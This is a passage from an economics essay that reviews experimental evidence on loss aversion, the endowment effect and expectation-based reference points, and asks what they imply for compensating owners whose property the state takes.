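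Zeif and Yechiam suspected that the design had produced part of this result. In one version, the possible gain was always $100 and the losses were $10, $25, $50 and $100. No loss was larger than the gain, so people could show strong loss aversion but not the opposite. They calculated that random answers would produce an average λ of about 3.5. The losses also rose steadily, which might encourage people to pick the best gamble on the list and refuse the rest.

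Zeif and Yechiam first repeated the original tasks with 400 people online and found loss aversion, as Mrkva and colleagues had. Only 22.8 percent accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6. Putting the same gambles in random order reduced the average λ from 1.59 to 1.32. In the next experiment, they also balanced the losses around the gain, so that people who could win $6 stood to lose between $4 and $8. About half now accepted the even chance of winning or losing $6. The table shows this and later results with balanced gambles.

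| Amount to win or lose | Share who accepted | Average λ |
|---|---|---|
| $6, hypothetical | 50.7% | 0.92 |
| $6, real money | 68.5% | 0.64 |
| $10, hypothetical | 63.8% | Not estimated |
| $20, hypothetical | 49.8% | About 1 |
| $40, hypothetical | 34.5% | 1.16 |
| $100, hypothetical | 33.5% | 1.64 |

Each λ except the one at $20 comes from several gambles with the same gain and different losses. The λ of about 1 at $20 was inferred from the even split in people's choices.

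Diminishing marginal utility is far too weak to explain the caution at $100, so the loss aversion at this level seems real, though weaker than in the original experiments.

If λ keeps rising with the amount at stake, the case for protecting houses and farms is stronger than these small gambles suggest. But the 1992 students showed a slight trend in the opposite direction, and Bleichrodt and L'Haridon found loss aversion at small stakes too. The $6 result with real money also calls for caution, because participants were gambling with $8 the researchers had just given them, and people may be freer with such money. So we cannot confidently extend any of these trends from a hundred dollars to the price of a house.

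### People who are not loss averse

Most of the evidence so far comes from students or from people who volunteer for online studies. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, offered a representative sample of 1,000 American adults an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. Someone who weighs gains and losses equally should refuse this gamble, because it loses $1 on average. Sixty percent of the sample accepted it, compared with 28 percent of undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh.

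Chapman and colleagues also asked 87 experts to predict these results. On average, the experts expected 31 percent of the students and 30 percent of the public to accept the gamble, which was nearly right for the students but badly wrong for the public. Only 10 percent of the experts said they would accept it themselves. Academics who find loss aversion obvious may be generalizing from people like themselves.

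The researchers then estimated each person's λ from a series of choices, using a computer program that picked each question based on earlier answers. They called people with a λ below 1 "loss tolerant". Among the 1,000 adults, 57 percent were loss tolerant with a longer set of questions and 47 percent with a shorter one. The share was 55 percent in an earlier survey of 2,000 people and between 16 and 32 percent in comparable groups of students. The program started from the assumption that people were loss averse, with an average λ of 2.3, so it was not biased towards finding loss tolerance.

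Only 39 percent of the same sample preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a certain $5.90, so most people were cautious when they had nothing to lose. This suggests that a general taste for gambling among Americans does not explain their loss tolerance. People also seem to have treated the losses as real, even though Chapman and colleagues had given them a stock of points to play with. A model in which people counted gains and losses from zero predicted 74 percent of their choices correctly, while a model in which they counted the stock as part of their winnings predicted 59 percent, little better than guessing. Carelessness does not explain the result either, because 53 percent of those who passed every attention check were still loss tolerant.

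The trait also seems fairly stable. About six months after the earlier survey, 71 percent of the people who had been loss tolerant still were. Outside the survey, loss-tolerant people gambled more often and kept a larger share of their savings in the stock market than loss-averse people did.

These findings seem to conflict with the average of 1.955, and especially with Brown and colleagues' higher estimates from general-population studies. The design of earlier surveys may partly explain the conflict. Chapman and colleagues noted that one well-known survey, with a median λ of 2.38, offered people 56 gambles, none of which lost money on average, so a strongly loss-tolerant person would have looked much the same as someone with a λ of 1. However, Chapman and colleagues' own gambles involved small amounts, and Zeif and Yechiam's results suggest that fewer people might have been loss tolerant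 if the losses had been $100.

Property owners may also differ from the population as a whole. People with more education and more financial assets tended to be more loss averse, even after the researchers controlled for other differences. But 55 percent of loss-tolerant people owned their homes, compared with 59 percent of the rest, so a policy that affects homeowners in general would reach many people in both groups.

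### What an average does to a rule

An average can describe a group well without accurately describing anyone in it. Zeif and Yechiam gave the example of one person who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) and another who weighs gains twice as heavily as losses (λ = 0.5). They have equally strong but opposite biases, yet their mean λ is 1.25, which looks like mild loss aversion.

Suppose 100 people each own a plot that gives them 10 units of consumption utility. Half are loss-tolerant, with a λ of 0.8, and half are loss-averse, with a λ of 3.2, so the mean is 2. Someone else would get 15 units from each plot, so k is 1.5. If λ measures well-being, taking a plot from a loss-tolerant owner raises the total by 7 units, and taking one from a loss-averse owner lowers it by 17. Taking all the plots therefore lowers the total by 500 units, while taking only the loss-tolerant owners' plots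 would raise it by 350.

A government that must treat all owners alike should use the mean here, even though nobody has a λ of 2. But it would need the mean for the owners it is dealing with. The figure of 1.955 is an average over papers, many of them about students, and it combines means, medians and estimates for whole groups. In Chapman and colleagues' main sample, a third had a λ below 0.57 and only a third had one above 1.23. If owners were like them, a k of 1.25 would be enough to justify about two transfers in three.

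The government often does not have to treat all owners alike. It could offer to buy the plots before forcing anyone to sell. If money is worth the same to everyone, the loss-tolerant owners would accept any price worth more than 8 units, while the others would hold out for more than 32. This mix of owners is therefore a better argument for trying voluntary purchase first than for a rule that stops transfers when k is below 2.

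Loss tolerance is also a problem for the welfare argument. If an owner's λ is 0.8, taking her field and giving it to someone who would get only 9 units from it raises total welfare, because she loses 8. Few people would think this a good reason to take her field. But if we ignore her fondness for risky bets, we need a reason to count her neighbour's dislike of them in his favour.

### From small gambles to land and houses

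None of these experiments tested losses as large as the loss of a home. The students in the 1992 study considered hypothetical losses of up to $150, while a taking could cost a family half its wealth. If utility is logarithmic, diminishing marginal utility alone makes losing half one's wealth matter 1.71 times as much as gaining the same amount. If loss aversion doubled this, the loss would matter about 3.4 times as much as the gain. If the overall ratio stayed at 2, loss aversion would contribute a factor of only about 1.17. We can't determine which is closer to the truth from experiments with gambles of around $100.

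This matters for testing whether k is greater than λ, because k already includes the effect of diminishing marginal utility. Suppose a researcher found that people would risk losing half their wealth only for a chance to gain much more. If a government used the full ratio of that gain to the loss as λ, it would count the effect of diminishing marginal utility twice.

A person who turns down a gamble stays where she was, so some of what researchers measure as loss aversion may be a preference for leaving things alone. When Zeif and Yechiam asked people to accept or reject a $6 gamble, the average λ was 1.00, and when they asked people to choose between the gamble and getting nothing, it was 0.84. An owner whose land the state takes by force cannot refuse. She may resent the compulsion as well as miss the land, and experiments with voluntary bets don't measure that resentment. Estimates from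 gambles could therefore overstate or understate her loss.

The finding that people differ in loss aversion is more likely to carry over to property than any particular value of λ. A town that plans to clear a street should expect some residents to be far more reluctant than others, but it could not easily identify them by offering them gambles. A resident who happily bets $12 to win $10 may be just as unwilling as her neighbours to part with her house. Mrkva and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between people's λ and the gap between their selling and buying prices. When Zeif and Yechiam put the gambles in random order and used lottery tickets instead of model cars as the goods for sale, the correlation fell to 0.16. In Chapman and colleagues' surveys, most people showed an endowment effect, but it was not correlated with their loss aversion.

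## Does the endowment effect show that losing property is worse than gaining it?

Choices between gambles are a poor guide to how people would feel about losing a house. Experiments in which people buy and sell ordinary goods are a better guide, because the sellers actually give something up. In the best-known ones, owners of coffee mugs wanted roughly twice as much for them as other people offered. An owner may ask a high price because parting with the mug would hurt, but she may also be afraid of selling too cheaply or see no reason to trade. These motives have different implications for takings.

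### The mug markets

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, began with 44 students in a law and economics class at Cornell University. The students first traded tokens, and the experimenters told each student how much cash a token would be worth to them, from $0.25 to $8.75. For each price on a list, owners marked whether they would sell and the others marked whether they would buy. The experimenters then announced the price at which supply met demand. The predicted number of trades was 11 in each of three rounds, and the students made 12, 11 and 10. They evidently understood the forms, and nothing about the market itself discouraged trade.

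Next, every other student received a university mug that sold for $6 in the bookstore. Since only their seats determined who got one, the 22 owners and 22 non-owners should have liked mugs about equally, and some non-owners would have wanted a mug more than some owners did. If owning a mug made no difference to its value, about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. The students filled in the same kind of form four times, knowing that the experimenters would pick one round at random and carry out its trades for real money. They made 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades.

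The table shows this result alongside others from the same series.

| Goods | Trades predicted | Trades made | Median asking price | Median offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugs, four rounds | 11 | 1 to 4 | $5.25 | $2.25 to $2.75 |
| Pens, four rounds | 11 | 4 to 5 | $1.75 to $2.50 | $0.75 |
| Folding binoculars, four rounds | 9.5 | 3 to 4 | $1.25 to $1.75 | $0.75 |
| Mugs, price drawn at random | 14.5 | 6 | $5.75 | $2.25 |

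In the experiment in the last row, owners asked more than twice as much as buyers offered, even though they could not push the market price up by asking for more than they really wanted. The 59 students, at Simon Fraser University, knew that the price would be random, so exaggerating could only lose owners a sale they wanted.

Bargaining face to face did not help much either. Thirty-five pairs of students haggled first over a ticket worth $3 to its owner and $5 to the other person, and 29 pairs made a deal. Each pair then haggled over a chocolate bar that one of the two had won. By chance, half the pairs (17.5) would be expected to make a sale, but only seven did.

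### Sellers, buyers and choosers

A gap between asking prices and offers could come from owners' reluctance to give up a mug or from buyers' reluctance to part with their money. Only the owners' reluctance supports the case against takings. To separate the two, Kahneman and colleagues divided 77 students into three groups. Sellers had a mug and stated the prices at which they would sell it. Buyers had no mug and stated the prices at which they would buy one. Choosers also had no mug, and at each price they chose between being given a mug and being given that amount of money. The median values were $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers.

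Sellers and choosers face the same outcomes, since each goes home with either a mug or some cash and neither spends anything. The only difference is that sellers already have the mug. The $4.00 gap between sellers and choosers therefore reflects reluctance to give the mug up, and the $0.25 gap between choosers and buyers reflects reluctance to pay. The comparison also shows that sellers did not ask for more merely because the gift of a mug had made them richer than buyers.

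Comparing sellers with choosers gives a cleaner estimate of λ than comparing sellers with buyers, because choosers pay nothing. If loss aversion is the whole explanation, dividing the sellers' value by the choosers' value gives a λ of about 2.3.

Kahneman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 117 students at the University of British Columbia and left the price tags on the mugs. The medians were $7.00 for sellers, $3.50 for choosers and $2.00 for buyers, which implies a λ of 2. This time $1.50 of the $5.00 gap between sellers and buyers came from reluctance to pay. The conclusion that buyers hardly mind spending money therefore rests mostly on the smaller experiment.

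A homeowner who receives the market price for a compulsory purchase is in much the same position as the sellers, except that she cannot refuse. If the extra $3.50 or $4.00 that the sellers asked for reflects real harm, she suffers a similar harm on a much larger scale.

### Training and misunderstanding

When an experimenter draws the price at random, people do best by stating what the item is really worth to them, but they may not realize this. Suppose a mug is worth $4 to its owner, and she asks $6 out of habit, as she might at a flea market. If the random price is $5, she keeps the mug when she could have sold it for $1 more than it is worth to her.

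Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap*, tried to eliminate such mistakes by combining all the safeguards they had found in earlier experiments. They kept answers anonymous, used a pricing method that rewards honesty, and trained people in how it worked. Participants also had 14 rounds of paid practice with lotteries before they valued a mug. The gap for mugs disappeared, and Plott and Zeiler concluded that the gaps in earlier experiments may not be evidence of loss aversion.

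In a published comment on this paper, Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) pointed out that people selling lotteries in the practice rounds had asked considerably more than people buying them had offered, and that the gap persisted. They repeated the experiment and confirmed both results, finding a gap for lotteries but none for mugs. If training removes the gap by correcting a misunderstanding about prices, it is odd that it did so only for mugs.

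In their reply, *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory* (2010), Plott and Zeiler said that they had never claimed to remove every gap, though they admitted that two sentences in their abstract might mislead readers. They attributed the lottery prices to confusion about lotteries. Some of the practice lotteries always paid the same sum, such as 20 pence, so anyone who understood the task should have priced them within a few pence of that sum. In an average round, about 23 percent of Isoni and colleagues' participants failed to do so, compared with 3.4 percent of Plott and Zeiler's.

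Plott and Zeiler also suspected that people expect the higher prize when selling a lottery and the lower one when buying it. If so, buyers and sellers disagree about the odds and are not valuing the same thing. In Isoni and colleagues' data, 14 percent of the buying prices for larger lotteries were no higher than the smallest possible prize, compared with 1.8 percent of the selling prices. But this explanation was only a conjecture, and most people's prices were not this extreme.

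A third team, Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), could not reproduce the result for mugs. They used similar training in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap* and still found a gap. It remained even among people who had never, during practice, picked an option that was worse whatever happened, so misunderstanding can hardly explain the gap in this group.

Isoni and colleagues suggested another explanation for the missing mug gap. The participants had received cash for turning up, and perhaps the buyers spent it more freely than their own money. In that case, the cash raised the buyers' offers, and the training may not have made owners any less reluctant to sell. Plott and Zeiler replied that the natural test would be to repeat the 1990 experiment with a cash payment added, which Isoni and colleagues had not done.

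If training does remove the gap by correcting mistakes, this weakens the case for using owners' asking prices to measure harm. Practice with lotteries does not make a mug less useful or its loss less painful, so an untrained owner who asks for twice as much would be overstating what she stands to lose.

### Experienced traders and repeated markets

At shows for collectors of sports cards and memorabilia, the economist John List gave people one item and offered to swap it for another of similar value. Ordinary visitors tended to keep what they were given, but dealers, who trade regularly, swapped about as often as we would expect if ownership made no difference. In 2004 he reported a similar contrast with mugs and chocolate bars, so the dealers' willingness to trade extended to things they didn't deal in.

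List's finding suggests that reluctance to trade is weakest among people who trade for a living. He attributed this to experience, although people who part with things easily may also be more likely to become dealers. The finding is less informative about homeowners, most of whom sell only a few homes in their lives.

Repeated auctions also seem to reduce the gap. Isoni (2011), in *The Willingness-To-Accept/Willingness-To-Pay Disparity in Repeated Markets*, described experiments in which the ratio of selling to buying prices started at two or more and often fell close to one after ten rounds. However, most of these experiments used an auction in which the second-highest bid sets the price for buyers and the second-lowest sets it for sellers, so buyers keep seeing high prices and sellers keep seeing low ones. If people merely adjust their bids towards the last price they saw, the gap will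 close without anyone learning more about what the good is worth to them.

Another experiment supports this suspicion. With ten traders, the researchers let the ninth-highest bid set the price for buyers and the ninth-lowest asking price set it for sellers, so buyers saw low prices and sellers saw high ones. Average offers fell from round to round and average asking prices rose, which widened the gap. The mug markets, in which both sides saw the same price, showed no clear trend. We should therefore be cautious about saying that markets teach owners to value their property correctly.

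### The gap for different kinds of goods

Coffee mugs are near the lower end of the range. Isoni cites Horowitz and McConnell's 2002 review of 45 studies, in which the median ratio of selling to buying prices was 2.6 and the mean was 7.2. The mean is higher because a few studies found very large ratios. Horowitz and McConnell found the lowest ratios for lotteries and other forms of money, higher ones for ordinary private goods, and the highest for things people do not normally buy and sell, such as clean air or safety. A later meta-analysis by Tuncel and Hammitt found a broadly similar pattern.

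We should not treat these ratios as values of λ, because people who demand a huge sum for a public park may be protesting against the idea of selling it. Kahneman and colleagues suggested that a sense that the sale is illegitimate contributes to the very high prices people demand for public goods. If the ratio for a park were 10 and we used it as λ, the state could not build a hospital there unless the hospital was worth more than ten times as much as the park.

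A further problem is that limited wealth can restrict what people are able to pay for a house, though it barely affects what they can pay for a mug. A family might live in a house worth $300,000 and refuse to sell it for less. If they did not own it, they might be able to borrow and save only $150,000 to buy it, however much they wanted it. Their selling price would be twice their buying price even if they were not loss averse. A chooser condition would solve the problem by asking people whether they would prefer to receive a house or a sum of money as a gift, but that experiment would be hard to run with real houses.

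### Why owners ask for more

Lunn and Lunn (2014) observed in *What Can I Get For It?* that researchers had still not agreed on what explains the gap. Four accounts have experimental support, and each implies a different loss from a taking.

Loss aversion fits the chooser experiments well. It is harder to reconcile with the surveys mentioned earlier, in which people's loss aversion was not correlated with the gap between their buying and selling prices. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, had 4,000 American adults price the same lottery tickets as both buyers and sellers. They chose lottery tickets so that the measures of loss aversion and the price gap would both concern money, which should have made a link easier to find. The price a person would accept for a ticket was also almost unrelated to the price that person would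 pay for it.

Chapman and colleagues mention two studies by other researchers that did find the expected link, one of a highly selected group of students and one of German adults who priced a physical object, though a later survey of a representative German sample found no link. In their own data, Chapman and colleagues found some signs of a link among the 5 to 10 percent of people with the highest scores on an intelligence test. The loss-aversion account may therefore describe the students in university experiments better than it describes property owners in general.

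According to a second account, owning something makes it more valuable to its owner. In 2009, Morewedge and colleagues gave some people a mug and asked what they would pay for an identical one. These buyers offered about as much as sellers asked, and more than people who owned no mug. The pain of giving up a mug does not easily explain this, because these buyers would give up only money. Plott and Zeiler favoured a related idea, that acquiring and owning a good can add to its value.

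But Kahneman and colleagues inferred from an experiment with pens that ownership mainly adds to the pain of giving something up, not to its appeal. Half of a class of 63 students received a pen, and the rest received a token for an unspecified gift. All of them then rated the attractiveness of six possible gifts, and the owners rated the pens no higher than the others did. But when offered a choice between a pen and two chocolate bars, 56 percent of the owners preferred the pen, compared with 24 percent of the rest. The two experiments used different measures, so neither settles the question.

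If owning a house makes it more valuable to its owner, a taking that transfers the house destroys one owner's attachment, but the new owner will become attached too. In the long run, the new owner's gain largely offsets the old owner's loss of that extra value. Students became reluctant to trade within minutes, but a family's attachment to the house where their children grew up may take decades to develop, so a new owner could not replace it quickly.

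Isoni proposed that people are afraid of bad deals. In his model, a mug is worth the same to a person whether or not she owns it, but she dislikes selling for less than she expected or buying for more. He drew on a study by Brown, in which people thought aloud while naming prices. They mentioned the pain of giving something up less than 3 percent of the time, and getting a good deal or avoiding a bad one 17 percent of the time. People are not always aware of their own reasons, so this evidence is only suggestive.

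Suppose v is what a mug is worth to someone and e is the price she expects, with v below e. Let b be how strongly she minds each dollar of a bad deal, and g how much she enjoys each dollar of a good one. In Isoni's model:

lowest selling price = (v + b × e) / (1 + b)

highest buying price = (v + g × e) / (1 + g)

If v is $3, e is $6, b is 2 and g is 0, she will sell for no less than $5. At that price she gets $2 more than the mug is worth to her but $1 less than the price she expected, which bothers her as much as losing $2. As a buyer, she would pay up to $3. For someone who values the mug above the expected price, b and g change places in the formulas. If v is $9, she will sell for $9 but pay no more than $7.

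The model therefore predicts that people who don't much like mugs will ask for more than a mug is worth to them, while those who love mugs will offer less. Lunn and Lunn found a similar pattern when they re-analysed seven experiments with the original design. Compared with what people chose when they could have either the good or money, selling prices were disproportionately high among those who valued the good least, and buying prices disproportionately low among those who valued it most. Simple loss aversion would raise everyone's selling price by the same proportion.

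If owners mainly fear a bad deal, the state can avoid most of the harm of taking their land by paying a price they regard as fair. On this account, a farmer who expects $400,000 for her land and receives that amount would resent only being forced to sell. If she received $300,000, she would lose money and also feel cheated.

The last account is inertia. Gal (2006), in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, argued that people keep what they have unless they have a reason to change. He asked 110 students to imagine owning a quarter from the Denver or Philadelphia mint and being able to swap it for one from the other mint with almost no time or effort. More than 85 percent chose to keep their coin. Loss aversion does not explain this, because nobody feels a loss when swapping one quarter for another.

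Gal thought that preferences are usually vague. A student may have no clear preference between a mug and any sum from about $3 to $7. As an owner, she will not sell until the price passes $7, and as a buyer she will not pay more than $3. Chapman and colleagues discussed a similar theory in which people are unsure what a good is worth and act cautiously, selling only for the highest value they think plausible and paying only the lowest.

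Two findings count against inertia as the main cause. Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked people for price ranges instead of single figures, and the whole buying range tended to lie well below the whole selling range. Gal replied that these ranges differed from the vague zone he had in mind. The chooser experiment seems harder for him to explain. Choosers started with neither the mug nor the money, so inertia should not have led them to favour either. Their median values were $3.12 and $3.50, although on Gal's account we might expect values near the middle of the $3 to $7 range.

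If inertia were the cause, an owner might not be much worse off after a paid taking, because she had no clear preference for keeping the land. Her asking price would be the top of a range of plausible values, and her actual loss could be anywhere in that range.

Suppose a landowner would pay the equivalent of 10 units of utility for her plot if she did not own it, but asks for the equivalent of 20 because she does. Someone else would get 15 units from using it. The table compares the explanations, assuming that each one accounts for the entire gap, that the owner receives a price she thinks fair, and that money is worth the same to everyone.

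| Explanation | Owner's loss | Recipient's gain | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion, if it reflects well-being | 20 | 15 | −5 |
| Attachment | 20 | 15, then 25 once equally attached | −5, then +5 |
| Fear of a bad deal | 10 | 15 | +5 |
| Inertia | Between 10 and 20 | 15 | Between −5 and +5 |

The same asking price can therefore support opposite decisions. The chooser experiments suggest that reluctance to give things up accounts for a large part of the gap, but loss aversion doesn't explain all of it. A government that took λ directly from asking prices would probably protect owners too much.

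### Property for use and property for sale

Like the wine merchant selling Bordeaux, the students who traded tokens showed no endowment effect, because a token was worth only the cash they could get for it. If you trade a $5 bill for $6, you don't feel that you have lost $5. Novemsky and Kahneman argued in 2005 that giving up a good does not count as a loss when the owner exchanges it as she intended. Gal quotes their suggestion that a shopper will probably not be loss averse when exchanging a good for a nearly identical one.

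The endowment effect also depends on how easily the owner can replace the property. Kahneman and colleagues noted that owners will not be reluctant to sell something if they can easily buy a perfect substitute for less. They expected the effect for things that people bought to use and cannot easily replace, such as works of art, tickets for a sold-out event and a pleasant view. A house that its owner lives in fits this description well, as do wedding rings and family photographs. A family farm fits it less well, and a plot of standard farmland that the owner rents out fits it poorly, because the rent from another plot would serve her just as well.

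Shares and cash are at the other extreme. An investor who receives the market price for her shares can buy the same shares again. Investors can still experience losses. Kahneman and colleagues pointed out that people trade fewer shares when prices have fallen, apparently because they don't want to sell for less than they once could have. But full payment would address this reluctance to accept a low price. If the state takes shares or cash without payment, the evidence on gambles is more relevant than the evidence on mugs.

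The welfare argument is harder to make for company property. Kahneman and colleagues predicted that firms would also be reluctant to give up things they had acquired by luck, such as landing rights and pollution permits, and divisions they would never consider buying today, but they did not test this in their experiments. Even if the prediction is true, it gives the welfare argument little support, because a firm has no feelings of its own and its owners may be better off without the asset. Kahneman and colleagues observed that share prices often rise when a firm finally sells such an asset.

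The experiments therefore support extra protection for homes and personal belongings much better than for shares, cash or company-owned land. Even for homes, the argument extrapolates from small gifts that students had owned for a few minutes. Kahneman and colleagues had the impression, from informal trials, that the effect was more consistent when people physically received an object than when they had only a chance of getting it or a right to it later. If that holds for larger things, the evidence supports protecting a family already living in a house more strongly than a buyer who is due to move in next year.

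## Do people measure losses from what they own or from what they expect?

A tenant whose lease ends next year has a house but does not expect to keep it, while a buyer who will move into a house next year expects to live there but does not have it yet. Loss aversion is a reason to protect the tenant if people measure losses from what they have, and the buyer if they measure losses from what they expect.

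The mug experiments cannot settle this question, because the students who received mugs presumably also expected to take them home. In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) noted that virtually all the evidence for the status quo as the reference point has this problem. They proposed that people measure gains and losses from what they recently expected. On this view, a person who misses a concert she expected to attend feels worse than someone who never expected to go.

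Their proposal also explains some exceptions to the endowment effect. Wine merchants expect to sell their stock, and the dealers at List's card shows may seldom have expected to keep what they had just acquired. A merchant may, however, feel a failed sale as a loss of money.

### A model with expectations

Let c be the consumption utility a person gets and r the consumption utility she expected. In its simplest form, the model is:

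well-being = c + η(c − r) if c is at or above r

well-being = c + ηΛ(c − r) if c is below r

Here η is the weight of gain-loss utility relative to consumption utility, and Λ is how many times as much a loss counts as an equal gain within gain-loss utility. An unexpected gain of one unit adds 1 + η to well-being, and an unexpected loss of one unit removes 1 + ηΛ. The loss-aversion ratio that researchers measure in choices is therefore:

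λ = (1 + ηΛ) / (1 + η)

If η is 1 and Λ is 3, λ is 4/2, or 2. Λ is larger than λ because gains and losses count equally in consumption utility, which reduces the overall asymmetry. Other combinations also give a λ of 2, such as an η of 0.5 and a Λ of 4.

People are often unsure what will happen. In the model, they compare the outcome with each one they thought possible and weight each comparison by its probability. So someone who expected either nothing or $100 and gets $50 feels a gain compared with nothing and a loss compared with $100.

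Suppose two owners each get 10 units of consumption utility from a plot of land, and the state takes both plots. The first owner was certain she would keep hers. With an η of 1 and a Λ of 3, her gain-loss utility is 3 × (0 − 10), or −30. The second owner thought there was an even chance of a taking, so she gives half weight to the comparison with keeping the plot, which contributes −15, and half to the comparison with having nothing, which contributes 0. Her gain-loss utility is therefore −15, half the first owner's loss. If people measured losses from what they own, both owners would have a gain-loss utility of −30.

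However, the second owner would also have felt some relief if she had kept her plot. To decide whether a taking raises total well-being, we must compare losing the plot with keeping it. The table does this for three owners. It assumes that the recipient is a person with the same η and Λ who expected nothing, so she gains 20 units of well-being for every 10 units of use.

| Chance the owner gave to keeping the plot | Gain-loss utility if she loses it | Gain-loss utility if she keeps it | Total difference, including use | k needed to justify the taking |
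|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −30 | 0 | 40 | More than 2 |
| 50% | −15 | +5 | 30 | More than 1.5 |
| 0% | 0 | +10 | 20 | More than 1 |

If p is the chance the owner gave to keeping the plot, the test becomes k > 1 + p(λ − 1). The earlier test, k > λ, is the special case in which she was certain of keeping it (p = 1). The threshold depends only on λ and p, so we need to know η and Λ separately only to calculate the felt losses themselves. For example, with an η of 0.5 and a Λ of 4, the first owner's felt loss would be 20 instead of 30.

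### Working towards an expected sum

Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2011), in *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, tested whether expectations affect how long people work. They asked 120 students at the University of Bonn to count the zeros in tables of 150 zeros and ones. The students earned 20 cents for each correct table and could work for as long as they liked, up to an hour. Before starting, each student chose one of two closed envelopes. One entitled her to her earnings and the other to a fixed payment, which was €3 for half of the students and €7 for the rest. She opened her envelope only after she stopped working.

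On the standard view, the fixed payment should make no difference, because a student who draws the fixed-payment card gets the same sum however many tables she has counted. But a student who has earned €4 and might have received €7 will be disappointed if she draws the earnings card. She can rule out disappointment by working until she has earned exactly €7.

Students with the €3 payment stopped at €7.37 on average, and those with the €7 payment stopped at €9.22. In the €3 group, 15 percent stopped at exactly €3, compared with 1.7 percent of the €7 group. Only 3.3 percent of the €3 group stopped at exactly €7, compared with 16.7 percent of the €7 group.

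Abeler and colleagues used two further groups of 60 to test whether students stopped at these sums merely because the instructions kept mentioning them. One group's cards offered either €8 or their earnings plus €5. The number €3 never appeared, but stopping there still protected students from disappointment because both cards would then pay €8, and 13.3 percent did so. The other group always received their earnings and had an even chance of an extra €3. Stopping at €3 did not protect them from disappointment, and only 3.3 percent stopped there.

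The experiment is good evidence that an expectation formed less than an hour earlier can serve as a reference point. But the students owned none of the money when they started, so the experiment does not show that expectations matter more than possession.

### Keeping or swapping

Experiments with objects resemble a taking more closely. In *Expectations as Endowments*, Ericson and Fuster (2011) gave people an item and varied the chance that they would be allowed to trade it. Those with a lower chance were more likely to choose to keep the item. In a second experiment, people given a high chance of obtaining an item set selling prices 20 to 30 percent higher than people given a low chance. Ericson and Fuster concluded that expectations determine reference points "at least in part".

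Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, tried to isolate the role of expectations more completely. They treated a mug and a pen alike except in how likely people were to end up with each. If expectations alone cause the endowment effect, people should come to prefer the item they are more likely to get. Heffetz and List found little such effect.

In *Randomizing Endowments*, Cerulli-Harms, Goette and Sprenger (2019) used a different method with 930 people. Some participants knew that the experimenters might make them swap their item whatever they chose, so they could not count on keeping it. The results tentatively supported the idea that expectations matter, but they varied with small changes in the design.

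### Loss-averse and gain-seeking people

The researchers in all these experiments assumed that everyone is loss averse. In *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) argued that this assumption could explain the conflicting results, because a change in expectations should push loss-averse and gain-seeking people in opposite directions. Gain-seeking people, whom Chapman and colleagues called loss tolerant, have a λ below 1 and therefore a Λ below 1.

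Suppose you have a thermos worth 5 units to you and could swap it for a picnic mat worth 4. If you try to keep the thermos, there is an even chance that the experimenter will make you swap anyway. You would then get 4.5 units of use on average, but whichever item you end up with, you will miss the other. With an η of 1 and a Λ of 2, this reduces your average by 2.25 units, to 2.25. Swapping voluntarily gives you 4 units for certain, so you should swap. With a Λ of 0.5, you would enjoy the uncertainty and get about 5.6 units on average by trying to keep the thermos.

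Campos-Mercade and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with 1,024 people in Bonn. They first gave each person one of two items and asked which she liked more, wanted more and would keep. They classified people who favoured the item they had been given as more loss averse. By this measure, 76 percent were loss averse and 24 percent gain-seeking. In the second stage, everyone received one of two new items. Some could keep or swap it, while others had a 50 percent chance of being forced to swap.

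On average, the threat of a forced swap made no difference, with about 38 percent of people choosing to swap whether or not they faced it. But people with high and low values of Λ reacted in opposite ways. The researchers estimated by regression that the threat raised the share choosing to swap from about 30 to 40 percent among people with a Λ of 2, and lowered it from about 51 to 28 percent among people with a Λ of 0.5.

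Goette, Graeber and colleagues (2020) calculated in an earlier draft, *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes and Expectations-Based Reference Points*, that the theory predicted an average effect of only 5.9 percentage points in this experiment. Detecting it reliably would take about 2,250 participants, so earlier experiments may have been too small to find an average effect even if expectations did matter.

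The 2026 paper also includes an experiment on effort, in which 500 people in San Diego transcribed rows of blurry Greek text. They always had an even chance of being paid by the row; otherwise, they would receive either $20 or nothing, regardless of how much they did. People planned to do roughly 26 percent more work when the $20 was likely than when it was unlikely, and the increase was larger among more loss-averse people. About 71 percent of the 453 people whose choices the researchers could analyse were loss averse.

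Sorting people this way explains quite well why swaps showed no average effect, but the theory does not fit all the results. Gain-seeking people should have worked less when the $20 was likely, yet they worked slightly more. In the swapping experiment, the threat should have made everyone with a Λ above 1 more willing to swap, but the effect became positive only at about 1.5. Even a regression that accounted for loss aversion explained only about 2 percent of the variation in who swapped.

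The estimated share of gain-seeking people is also uncertain. The 2020 draft put the share at 38 percent, using the same 1,024 participants. Campos-Mercade and colleagues acknowledged that some of their estimates depend heavily on technical assumptions. With η set at 1, their average Λ was 1.49 for swaps and 1.65 for effort. These correspond to λ values of about 1.25 and 1.33, closer to the lower of the meta-analytic averages than to 2.

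The two effort experiments also produced conflicting evidence on whether choices in gambles show who is most sensitive to expectations. Abeler and colleagues found that students who were more loss averse in gambles stopped closer to the fixed payment. In San Diego, loss aversion in gambles did not predict how people responded to the change in expectations.

Campos-Mercade and colleagues accepted that other things, including what people already have, may affect behaviour. In a review of the endowment effect, Ericson and Fuster suggested that the theory may need more than one reference point. If so, both the buyer and the tenant have some claim. Suppose possession and expectation count equally, and λ is 2. A tenant who is certain she must leave would still give half the weight to a comparison with keeping the house, so k would have to exceed 1.5 to justify giving the house to someone else.

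### How quickly reference points adjust

In this model, a loss stops hurting once the owner's reference point has fallen to match her new situation. She still lacks the use of the land, but she no longer compares her life with one in which she has it. The total harm therefore depends on how long her reference point takes to adjust.

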